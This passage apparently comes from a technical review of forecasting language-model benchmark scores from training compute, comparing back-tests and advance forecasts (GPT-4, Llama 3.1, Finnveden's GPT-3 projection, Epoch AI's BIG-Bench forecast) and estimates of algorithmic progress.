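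A third law replaced compute with the probability a model gives to the benchmark's reference solutions. On GSM8K, its constants stayed almost the same even when the fit used only models 5 orders of magnitude below the target. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this promising for long-range forecasts. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall, since they were slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many. Stable constants show that small and large models give the same curve, but that curve can still miss the target.

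The third law's exponent was less stable on MATH, where it stayed stable over only about 2 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 for the compute law. To use the third law, a forecaster would first have to predict the probability that a future model will assign to the reference solutions, because nobody can measure it before the model is trained.

### When the small models score almost nothing

Fitting to models closer to the target in compute does not always help much. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the GSM8K score of Marin's largest model by fitting a sigmoid to smaller models. When they used only models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, 3 OOMs below the target, the prediction was 13 points too low. When they included models up to 10²² FLOP, 1 OOM below the target, it was still 12 points too low. The true score was 25.9%, so both predictions were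 about half the true score. Marin had predicted the same model's loss to within 0.2%.

The sigmoid failed because every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, and many different curves fit scores like these. In another test, which used two small Qwen2.5 models and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the sigmoid predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%.

To get more information from weak models, van Adrichem and colleagues gave them hints. In the version that worked best on the Delphi ladder, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped to choose each token of the answer. The hint level H set how much influence it had, and H = 0 was the ordinary test. Scores rose smoothly with H, even for models that scored near zero without help. The researchers then fitted one S-curve to all the results, in which the score depends on

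β₁ · log₁₀(C) + β₂ · H + β₃

In this formula, raising H by one has the same effect as adding β₂/β₁ orders of magnitude of compute. By giving small models hints, the researchers can therefore observe the part of the curve that only larger models reach without hints. To forecast the target, they set H to zero and C to the target's compute.

When fit to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, this forecast was within 3 points of the true score. Across nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the fit used only models with at most about 0.03% of the target's compute (3.5 orders of magnitude less). These fits averaged several training runs for most model sizes. With only one run at each size, the average error rose to 10.2 points.

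These results come from one ladder and one benchmark, and the target model had already been scored. The method also needs worked solutions and a suitable stronger model that uses the same tokens. The comparison may make the method look better than it is, because the standard forecast was a simple sigmoid with two constants. A two-step projection through task loss could also have used information from models that score near zero. Still, the sigmoid was fitted to the same models' ordinary scores, so its 13-point error came from a lack of information as well as from distance.

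### Predicting the end of a training run

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried another way to get information before benchmark scores become useful. They measured how well a model predicted each token of expert-written solutions, for example how often the expert's token was among its five most likely choices. They averaged each of ten such measures in eight ways, which gave 80 proxy metrics.

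They tested the metrics on OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. For ten benchmarks, they fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the score after 1.4 million steps, roughly 18 times as far into training. To choose a metric for each benchmark without looking at the final score, they fitted curves for all 80 metrics to the earlier checkpoints in that window and kept the metric that best predicted the later checkpoints.

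The average prediction error was 2.4 points using the proxy metrics, 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using compute. But the proxies were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. On HellaSwag all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, but the loss curve missed the final score by 9 points and the proxy curve by 0.3.

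A real forecaster would know the final compute in advance but would also have to predict the final value of the proxy or the loss. Patel and colleagues showed that the proxies themselves follow smooth curves, but over a shorter distance, about a factor of four. All these forecasts followed a single model through training. It is an open question whether the same curves hold from a small model to a large one.

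### The errors side by side

Some studies measure distance from the largest run in the fit, and others measure it from the combined compute of all the fitted runs, which gives a shorter distance. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, and its largest run used about 2 × 10²¹. Their two targets were therefore 1.5 and 1.9 orders of magnitude above the ladder's total compute, but 1.9 and 2.3 above its largest run.

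| Study | What it predicted | Distance in OOMs | Measured from | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 separate benchmarks | up to 0.8 | Largest run | 2.0 points |
| Epoch AI | BIG-Bench Hard average | 1 | Largest model | 6 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, sigmoid | GSM8K, one model | 1 | Largest run | 12 points |
| Patel and colleagues, proxies | 10 benchmarks, end of one run | 1.2 | Last checkpoint | 2.4 points |
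| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 benchmarks, one model | 1.3 | All runs combined | under 1 point |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7B | 8 separate benchmarks | 1.5 | All runs combined | 3.8 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13B | 8 separate benchmarks | 1.9 | All runs combined | 4.2 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | GSM8K, 1 or 100 attempts | about 2 | Largest checkpoint | about 10% of −ln(score) |
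| Marin | Loss, one model | 2.5 | Largest run | 0.2% of the loss |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, sigmoid | GSM8K, one model | 3 | Largest run | 13 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, hints | GSM8K, one model | 3 | Largest run | under 3 points |

Schaeffer and colleagues and Marin don't report their errors in benchmark points, so those errors can't be compared with the rest. The rows for Epoch AI and for Gadre and colleagues show the error in an average score, which is usually smaller than the average error on separate benchmarks because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored close to chance, which made their task easier.

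Distance alone explains little of the variation in error between these studies. At around 1 OOM, errors range from 2 to 12 points, depending mostly on how well the small models already score and whether they share a recipe. Within a single study, error usually grows with distance. None of the distances in the table exceeds 3 OOMs, so the error range for a forecast 5 OOMs ahead has to be extrapolated along with the score.

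## Long-range forecasts made in advance and how they turned out

Unlike a back-test, a forecast made before the target model exists cannot benefit from hindsight. A few such forecasts are now old enough to check. Developers who predicted the performance of their own next model report good accuracy over three to four orders of magnitude of compute. Forecasts that covered several developers' models were about right on average over one order of magnitude, but they predicted poorly how much compute it would take to solve a benchmark.

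### Finnveden's projection from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) estimates how much larger a model would have to be to score nearly as well as possible. It uses a four-step method, starting from the scores that Brown and colleagues had published for eight sizes of GPT-3.

Finnveden first put all the scores on one scale:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

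Finnveden partly guessed the maximum score. Where researchers had measured human performance, he assumed that a perfect model would score about 5% higher. For translation there was no good figure, so he chose a maximum himself.

Next he grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and gave each category equal weight in the average. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, about twice as many as a typical category, and its scores rose steeply in the largest models. Weighting every benchmark equally would have shown a sharp acceleration due mostly to arithmetic.

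He then plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss rather than its number of parameters. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which by Kaplan's laws was far more text than the small models needed. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a plot against parameters would have understated the gain from making models larger. He fitted straight lines and sigmoids running from 0 to 100% to the points. He thought the sigmoids were more sensible, though more likely to be too low than too high. He fitted no curve to ANLI, a test whose questions people had written to fool earlier language models, because only the full-size GPT-3 had begun to improve on it.

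The last step converted each loss into the compute needed to reach it. Kaplan's scaling law for parameters (N) and data (D) gave the combination that reached that loss with the least compute, and the formula 6ND gave the compute in FLOP.

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores would take at least about three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP), and that simply scaling up GPT-3 would more likely than not reach them within five to six (3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP). At 2020 prices, he put the cost at $1 billion for three orders of magnitude and $100 billion to $1 trillion for five to six. He thought better software might save about an order of magnitude, even after allowing for obstacles such as a shortage of text.

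He also guessed, about that shortage, that developers with enough money would gather at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, which by his count held slightly more than a trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens.

### The checks against PaLM and GPT-4

Finnveden first tested the projection in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), where he compared the scores of Google's PaLM with the unchanged curves he had fitted to GPT-3. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's parameter count and number of training tokens.

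The average score fell right on the trend, as did scores for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests, was above its curve, and question answering, sentence completion and Winograd tasks (working out what a pronoun refers to) were below theirs. Scores on ANLI, the test he had declined to extrapolate, improved a great deal.

Finnveden considered the match weak evidence. The weights in the average were arbitrary, and some of the benchmarks were already almost solved, so their scores had little room to rise. Google also claimed to have improved on the methods of 2020. If so, PaLM should have scored above a curve fitted to GPT-3. Since it only matched the curve, scale alone would have improved scores less than he projected.

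A year later he added two more models. For Google's PaLM-2 he relied on figures leaked to the broadcaster CNBC (340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens). Its training compute might have been equivalent to anything from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scores were close enough to the trend at both ends of that 3.6-fold range, so the test was lenient.

OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the benchmarks Finnveden was tracking. GPT-4 did better than projected on the harder half of the ARC science questions, worse on WinoGrande (a large set of pronoun puzzles) and DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic), and as projected on HellaSwag. The average was again on trend. Finnveden had expected better after three years of improved methods, and called GPT-4 perhaps slightly below trend on a very noisy measure.

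Both checks also spanned a much smaller range of compute than the original forecast. PaLM used 0.9 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. GPT-4 used 1.8 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, but Finnveden had added PaLM to the fit by then, so GPT-4 was only 0.9 orders of magnitude beyond the largest model it included.

### How a new scaling law moved the forecast

Finnveden made the biggest revision to the projection in the 2023 update by replacing Kaplan's scaling law with Hoffmann's. Under the new law, the same GPT-3 and PaLM results implied faster progress.

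Hoffmann's more even split between parameters and tokens reaches the same loss with less compute than Kaplan's, and the saving grows with size. For a rough estimate of the saving, suppose a developer scales up GPT-3 as in Finnveden's 2020 projection, with parameters growing as about C^0.57 and tokens as C^0.43, where C is compute. Hoffmann's printed constants then give the resulting model's loss and the minimum compute needed to reach that loss.

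| Compute above GPT-3, old proportions | Compute above GPT-3 for the same loss, best proportions | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2.1 OOMs | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 OOMs | 4.6 OOMs | 1 × 10²⁸ |

If models with equal loss get equal scores, the estimated distance to near-optimal performance falls from at least three orders of magnitude of compute to at least two, and the more likely distance falls from five or six to around four. One order of magnitude is also about what Finnveden allowed in 2020 for all software improvements.

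The conversion was uncertain. In 2022, a reader estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously needed 10²⁷. Finnveden objected that the estimate ignored the contradiction between Kaplan's own laws, and that nobody could compare the two teams' losses directly. In 2023, he worked around this by calculating the parameter and token counts that Kaplan's law would assign to each GPT-3 model's loss, then putting them into Hoffmann's formula. Using the models' actual counts instead gives compute figures that differ by a factor of 1.6 for the full GPT-3 and about four for the smallest models.

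Finnveden estimated from the new graph that a normalised score of 90% was about one order of magnitude of compute away and 95% about three. Going from 90% to 95% would therefore require about a hundred times more compute, but that part of the forecast depends on the upper tail of a sigmoid, where he had almost no data.

### Where Finnveden's benchmarks stand now

The table shows scores on the four benchmarks that Finnveden used to check GPT-4. The PaLM and GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and the Llama 3.1 scores come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). DeepSeek's two models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their compute is 6ND, where N counts only the active parameters.

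| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 85.2% | – | 85.1% | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 96.3% | 95.3% | 87.5% | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 96.1% | – | 82.2% | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | – | 85.7% | 79.5% | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – | 88.0% | 81.5% | 88.7 |

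GPT-4, trained with about 67 times the compute of GPT-3 (1.8 orders of magnitude), scored close to the maximum on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. For those two tests, the forecast of "at least three" orders of magnitude was too pessimistic, though the corrected figure of about two was nearly right. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, which is only three quarters of the way from chance to a perfect score. Its normalised average on all four tests, with 100% as the maximum, is 86%. Finnveden had written that he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase in compute brought near-optimal scores, and he was right about the average, which fell a little short of that level.

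Since then, scores on these tests have mostly stopped rising with scale. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model scored 83.5% on WinoGrande, slightly higher than its 405-billion-parameter model, and 59.0% on the reading test RACE, where the larger model scored 58.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and scored 0.1 points higher on DROP, 2.0 on WinoGrande, 2.3 on HellaSwag and 2.8 on TriviaQA. It scored 25 and 29 points higher on two newer tests of factual knowledge, so the larger model had learned more.

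Scores flatten at different levels for different developers, partly because their testing methods differ. GPT-4 was tested with ten worked examples before each HellaSwag question, and the DeepSeek models with none. Some of the high scores may also reflect test questions that leaked into the training text. Meta estimated that such overlap adds 14 points to its largest model's HellaSwag score.

The longer-range half of Finnveden's forecast can no longer be tested. Even Grok 4 used only 3.2 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3, and these benchmarks will be saturated by the time a model reaches five or six.

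### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI made two kinds of forecast for GPT-4 while it was still in training. The first was for the final loss on the company's own code, which it kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted

L = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained with the same methods, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. The largest of these models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and describes it as highly accurate. At four orders of magnitude, this is one of the longest successful loss forecasts on record.

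The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α / C^k

which is close to the power law that Krajewski and colleagues later used for many benchmarks. The predicting models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, a distance of three orders of magnitude. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished.

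OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the set, out of the forecast because very low pass rates are hard to measure. It sorted the rest into six groups of roughly 25 problems each, according to how well smaller models did on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the predictions for the other five groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

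OpenAI does not explain that miss, but one possible cause is that the formula has no constant term, so its predicted failure rate on easy problems falls toward zero as compute grows. If a model keeps failing a small share of those problems for reasons that more compute doesn't fix, such as ambiguous problem statements, the forecast score will be too high, and the error will appear first on the easiest problems.

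An accurate forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate also does not give the commonly quoted score, which is the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 0.5%, its ordinary average is about 25%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 5%. To predict GPT-4's published 67.0% on HumanEval, OpenAI would have needed the spread of pass rates within each group and a forecast for the 15 problems it had dropped, which a safety team would care about most because small models can't solve them.

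OpenAI said that inverse-scaling tasks, on which larger models tend to score worse, remained hard to predict. One of these, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Scores fell with size across OpenAI's earlier models, and extrapolating that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI registered no forecast for this task.

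Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of these forecasts. The company published them together with the results, gave no figures for the prediction errors, and did not say whether it had tried to predict other benchmarks. It hoped to register predictions for more capabilities before future training runs, and wanted this to become common practice.

### Meta's forecast for Llama 3.1

Meta forecast the ARC-Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter model in two steps. It trained smaller models, with up to 16 billion parameters, on 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP each. It took the best model size at each level of compute and fitted a line from these models' compute to their task loss. It then fitted a sigmoid from task loss to score. The final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.6 orders of magnitude more than the largest of the smaller runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* rounds this gap to four orders of magnitude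 and describes the forecast as only slightly too low.

Meta's forecast looks much better than those of Bhagia and colleagues, who used a similar method over about two orders of magnitude and missed by 10 and 11 points on the same benchmark, but Meta's task was easier.

Meta fitted the sigmoid to its older Llama 2 models as well as to the ladder. The largest of these has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The extrapolation from compute to task loss still covered 3.6 orders of magnitude, but the one from task loss to score covered fewer than two. Because the Llama 2 models already scored well, Meta could fit the upper part of the sigmoid to data instead of guessing it from weak models. The older models had a different data mix and tokenizer, which would have been a serious problem for a curve based on general loss but probably matters less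 for one based on task loss.

The finished model also scored close to the maximum, at 96.1%, so no forecast could have been more than 3.9 points too high. Even Meta's 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.7%. On a benchmark where the finished model scored 50%, the same error in task loss could have changed the forecast much more.

Meta showed a forecast only for ARC-Challenge, although it used a similar method to choose its training data. One published success is little evidence of how often the method works, but it does show that a two-step projection can succeed across nearly four orders of magnitude of compute when stronger models are available to fit the second curve.

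### Epoch AI's forecast for BIG-Bench

In June 2023 Epoch AI extended its S-curve for BIG-Bench to future models. It projected that the average score would pass 80%, which it treated as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave a 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both figures are in scaled compute, the amount an optimally trained model would need to reach the same loss.

GPT-4 should have been the first good test, but OpenAI left BIG-Bench out of its results after discovering that parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

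In July 2024 Meta reported that Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. If Meta trained it on as much text as the 405B model, about 15.6 trillion tokens, training took about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its scaled compute by Hoffmann's formula is almost the same. The model therefore passed 80% with about a ninth of the compute that Epoch AI had projected. The 405B model scored 85.9%, also with less compute than projected. Epoch AI was right that models would pass 80% before 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its central estimate was too high by about one order of magnitude.

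Leaked questions may have contributed to the early success, though it is unclear how much. Meta found that 95% of BIG-Bench Hard overlapped with its training text, and estimated that this raised the 70B model's score by 36 points and the 405B model's by 41. If that estimate is right, both models would score only about 45% on unseen questions. But the estimate compares the full test with the 5% of questions that showed no overlap, and those may be harder. The larger model did no better on them than the smaller one, which also suggests this.

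By early 2025, BIG-Bench Hard was of little use for comparing the latest models. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, report that these models scored above 90% and that developers had stopped including the test in their reports. They also found that the test was easier than it looked, because eight of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers and some tasks have shortcuts. For example, in a task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always mean a triangle. In *DeepSeek-V4*, three base models score between 86.9% and 87.6%, and the largest does not score highest.

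Kazemi and colleagues replaced every task with a harder one that tests similar skills, and kept increasing the difficulty until two reference models scored below 70% on each. On the new test, the best general-purpose model got 23.9% of the questions right, and the best model trained specially for reasoning got 54.2%. These results came less than two years after Epoch AI projected human-level scores on BIG-Bench, and models had already passed that level. The forecast covered only BIG-Bench's own questions, and "human level" meant a score of 80% on them.

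### One recipe or several

| Forecast | Distance | Models used for the fit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | 4 OOMs | Same recipe | Accurate |
| GPT-4, HumanEval without the 15 hardest problems | 3 OOMs | Same recipe | Mostly accurate, too high on the easiest problems |
| Llama 3.1 405B, ARC-Challenge | 3.6 OOMs | Same recipe, plus Llama 2 in the second step | Slightly too low |
| Finnveden, PaLM | 0.9 OOMs | GPT-3 | Average on trend, categories on both sides |
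| Finnveden, GPT-4 | 0.9 OOMs | GPT-3 and PaLM | Average of four on trend, three of them off it |
| Finnveden, near-optimal scores | 3 OOMs or more | GPT-3 | Two tests there after 1.8 OOMs, others levelled off lower |
| Epoch AI, 80% on BIG-Bench | Target of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 architectures | Passed with about a ninth of the compute |

OpenAI and Meta used the same methods for the small models and the large one, so better algorithms cannot explain why their forecasts came out right. This makes the forecasts fairly direct evidence that scaling itself is predictable. However, each company chose which forecasts to publish after seeing the results, and a developer whose forecast failed would have had little reason to mention it.

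Finnveden and Epoch AI published their forecasts before others produced the results, so nobody could discard the failures. But the developers of the target models had meanwhile improved their methods and data, which a curve based only on compute doesn't account for. Finnveden's matches with PaLM and GPT-4 were probably due partly to these improvements. If the newer models got more out of each FLOP than GPT-3 and still only reached the curve, then the curve was too steep, and this error cancelled the error of ignoring the improvements. He suspected this in both cases. For GPT-4 he also mentioned fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but OpenAI had measured these scores on the base model, before fine-tuning.

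In Epoch AI's case, no errors offset each other, and models reached the forecast scores early. Results on DROP show how much scores can differ at the same compute. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about as much training compute as PaLM, and both developers gave their model one worked example per question. PaLM scored 70.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 88.6, a difference of about 18 points that even a curve fitted perfectly to the models of 2022 would have missed.

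## Comparing models from different developers and years

The gap between PaLM and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is not unusual. Newer models tend to be both larger and better made than older ones, so fitting a single curve to many developers' models makes gains from better algorithms and data look like gains from compute.

### Equal compute, unequal scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives benchmark scores for 77 public models, with estimated training compute where possible. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B used similar amounts of training compute (3.9 × 10²³ and 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP). BLOOM scored 31% on MMLU and Qwen1.5-14B scored 69%, but their HellaSwag scores were only 5 points apart.

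Little of the 38-point gap on MMLU comes from how the two developers divided their compute between parameters and training tokens. BLOOM was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter and the Qwen model on nearly 290, but Hoffmann's printed constants give a loss of 1.99 for BLOOM and 1.96 for the Qwen model, a difference that about twice the compute would make up. Most of the gap must come from things the formula leaves out, such as better training text.

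A change in training recipe can also raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by further training Llama-2-7B on code-heavy data, which increased total training compute by about a quarter. The model's score on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 13% to 34%, while its MMLU score fell from 44% to 31%.

To see how this distorts a forecast, suppose a score rises by 6 points per OOM of compute as long as the recipe stays the same. One model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 30%. The next is trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and a new recipe that needs only a third of the compute for the same result. It performs like an old-recipe model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.48 OOMs above the first, so it scores 38.9%.

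A line through these two models rises by 8.9 points per OOM, almost 50% steeper than the true effect of compute. Five OOMs further on, the line predicts 83%, but scaling up the new recipe would give only 69%. The line would be right if every further tenfold rise in compute came with another threefold gain in efficiency, or a 243-fold gain over five OOMs. Those gains aren't guaranteed, because a developer can get the extra compute by suddenly spending far more on one run, without years of better methods.

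*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) measured this bias on a capability scale that combines 38 benchmarks. Across all models with known compute, capability rose by about 0.51 units per order of magnitude of compute. Within three families of Llama models, each made with one recipe, it rose by an average of 0.39. If the Llama average is right, the slope across all models is about 30% too steep. Over five orders of magnitude, the difference comes to 0.6 units, slightly more than the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on the same scale.

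### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Forecasters can correct for better recipes by using effective compute, which is the compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same performance. In the example above, the second model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, but its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is called algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data.

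*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by replacing N and D in Hoffmann's formula for loss with effective numbers of parameters and tokens that grow exponentially with the year of release. For example, if each parameter and each token counted for 1.7 times as much every year, a FLOP would count for about 3 times as much every year, which is roughly the rate the paper found for 2012 to 2023.

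Other estimates based on different evidence are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× a year by Gundlach and colleagues, who measured how fast the prices of open models fell and subtracted the fall in hardware prices.

Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted

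capability = k · ln(C) + b

where k is the effect of compute and b the quality of the recipe. They took k from the Llama families, calculated b for every other model, and measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16 to 60.

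The last column of the table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by five orders of magnitude at each rate, if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year. Without any algorithmic progress, it would take a little over seven years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Years for five OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.3 |
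| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined benchmark scale | 6× (range 1–50×) | 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Combined benchmark scale | 9× (range 3–40×) | 3.0 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, including post-training | 16–60× | 2.0–2.6 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. MIRI included post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and covered the years in which developers introduced reasoning models. These models use more computation to answer each question, which is not included in training compute. MIRI also drew its line through the models that were most efficient for their time. When Ho, Denain and colleagues did the same, their estimate rose from 6 to 9.

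The choice of k matters even more. The Llama 2 models give k = 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a gain of about 20-fold. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs and trust that estimate less. Each family has only four models.

The estimated contribution of better algorithms also depends on the target level of performance. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, old methods can reach an easy target with some extra compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. For a hard target, old methods might need almost unlimited compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and suggests that most of the gain may come from better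 data.

A forecaster should take the efficiency gain and the compute slope from the same estimate. If compute grows fivefold a year, then under the Llama 2 figures compute accounts for 0.32 units of yearly progress and better recipes for 0.26. Under the Llama 3.1 figures, compute accounts for 0.19 and recipes for 0.40. Both totals are just under 0.6 because both estimates have to match the same historical progress. Combining the 20-fold gain with the Llama 2 slope would give 0.92 units a year, over 50% more than either total.

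All these conversions also assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that an improvement might save a larger proportion at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided the problem of unequal training recipes by relating compute to a model's scores on standard benchmarks, and then relating those scores to the one they wanted to predict. They call the resulting formulas observational scaling laws because fitting them requires only existing models.

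They took the scores of the 77 models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. From these they calculated principal components, which are weighted combinations of the eight scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised mathematics and code, and a third that emphasised programming, raised this to about 97%.

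Within a family of models, each component S rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ · log(C) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently each family turns compute into ability. In the last step, one sigmoid for all families relates the three components to the score on the target task:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃)))

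This last formula does not include compute, so forecasters can use it for models whose training compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues also converted the result into the compute a Llama 2 model would need for the same score, a task-specific form of effective compute. On a word-unscrambling task, for example, their fitted curve gives a score of 9% at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of Llama-2-7B, 44% at ten times that compute and 85% at a hundred times.

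They fitted the curves for this task and another labelled emergent using 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B. They set a lower compute limit for two arithmetic tasks. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores much better than curves based on compute alone. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them on 20 new models four months later. The predictions held up well on the emergent tasks, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times the compute of Llama-2-7B. Predictions for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat inaccurate.

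The agent tests were harder because a model must take actions over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues used two sets of these tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and hid the top tenth of the models from the fit, including GPT-4 on both tests and Claude 2 on AgentBench. Curves fitted to the weaker models predicted the hidden models' scores accurately, although the hidden models were more than 10% ahead. HumanEval had a large weight in both predictions, which suggests that programming ability matters for agent tasks. When the researchers hid a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

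Some weights are harder to interpret. For three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far was on XWinograd, a set of pronoun puzzles in several languages. Skill with pronouns is unlikely to help a model subtract, so the XWinograd score probably reflects some other difference between the model families and might not predict subtraction in a new family.

Predicting GPT-4's agent scores also required its scores on the standard benchmarks, so nobody could have made the prediction before OpenAI trained the model. For a future model, a forecaster has to estimate ability from compute, using a line fitted to several models from the same family. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating scores from compute within one family typically takes at least five models and is unreliable even then. For both Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and Meta's OPT family, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor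 on another.

*Sloth* (Polo et al., 2024) describes a method designed to need fewer models. It also assumes that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine the scores on many benchmarks. The method uses data from many model families at once to estimate how these skills grow with parameters and training tokens, while allowing each family its own efficiency. A developer's small model can then help to predict its larger one without a full series of models of different sizes. The predictions depend mostly on the assumption that families share the same pattern of growth, which would fail if a new training recipe made scaling itself more effective.

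### The best score for a given amount of compute

A developer planning a training run may care more about the best result it can realistically achieve than about the average model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this best result from about 5,000 existing test results and 2,400 models they tested themselves. Most are open models that developers or hobbyists fine-tuned from a smaller number of base models.

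For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a sigmoid meant to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. The fit penalised a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushed the curve from the middle of the data to its upper edge. They didn't use the single best score because one odd model could determine it. On BIG-Bench Hard, one version of Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83%, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%.

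| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, harder than MMLU | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest problems in MATH | 54% |
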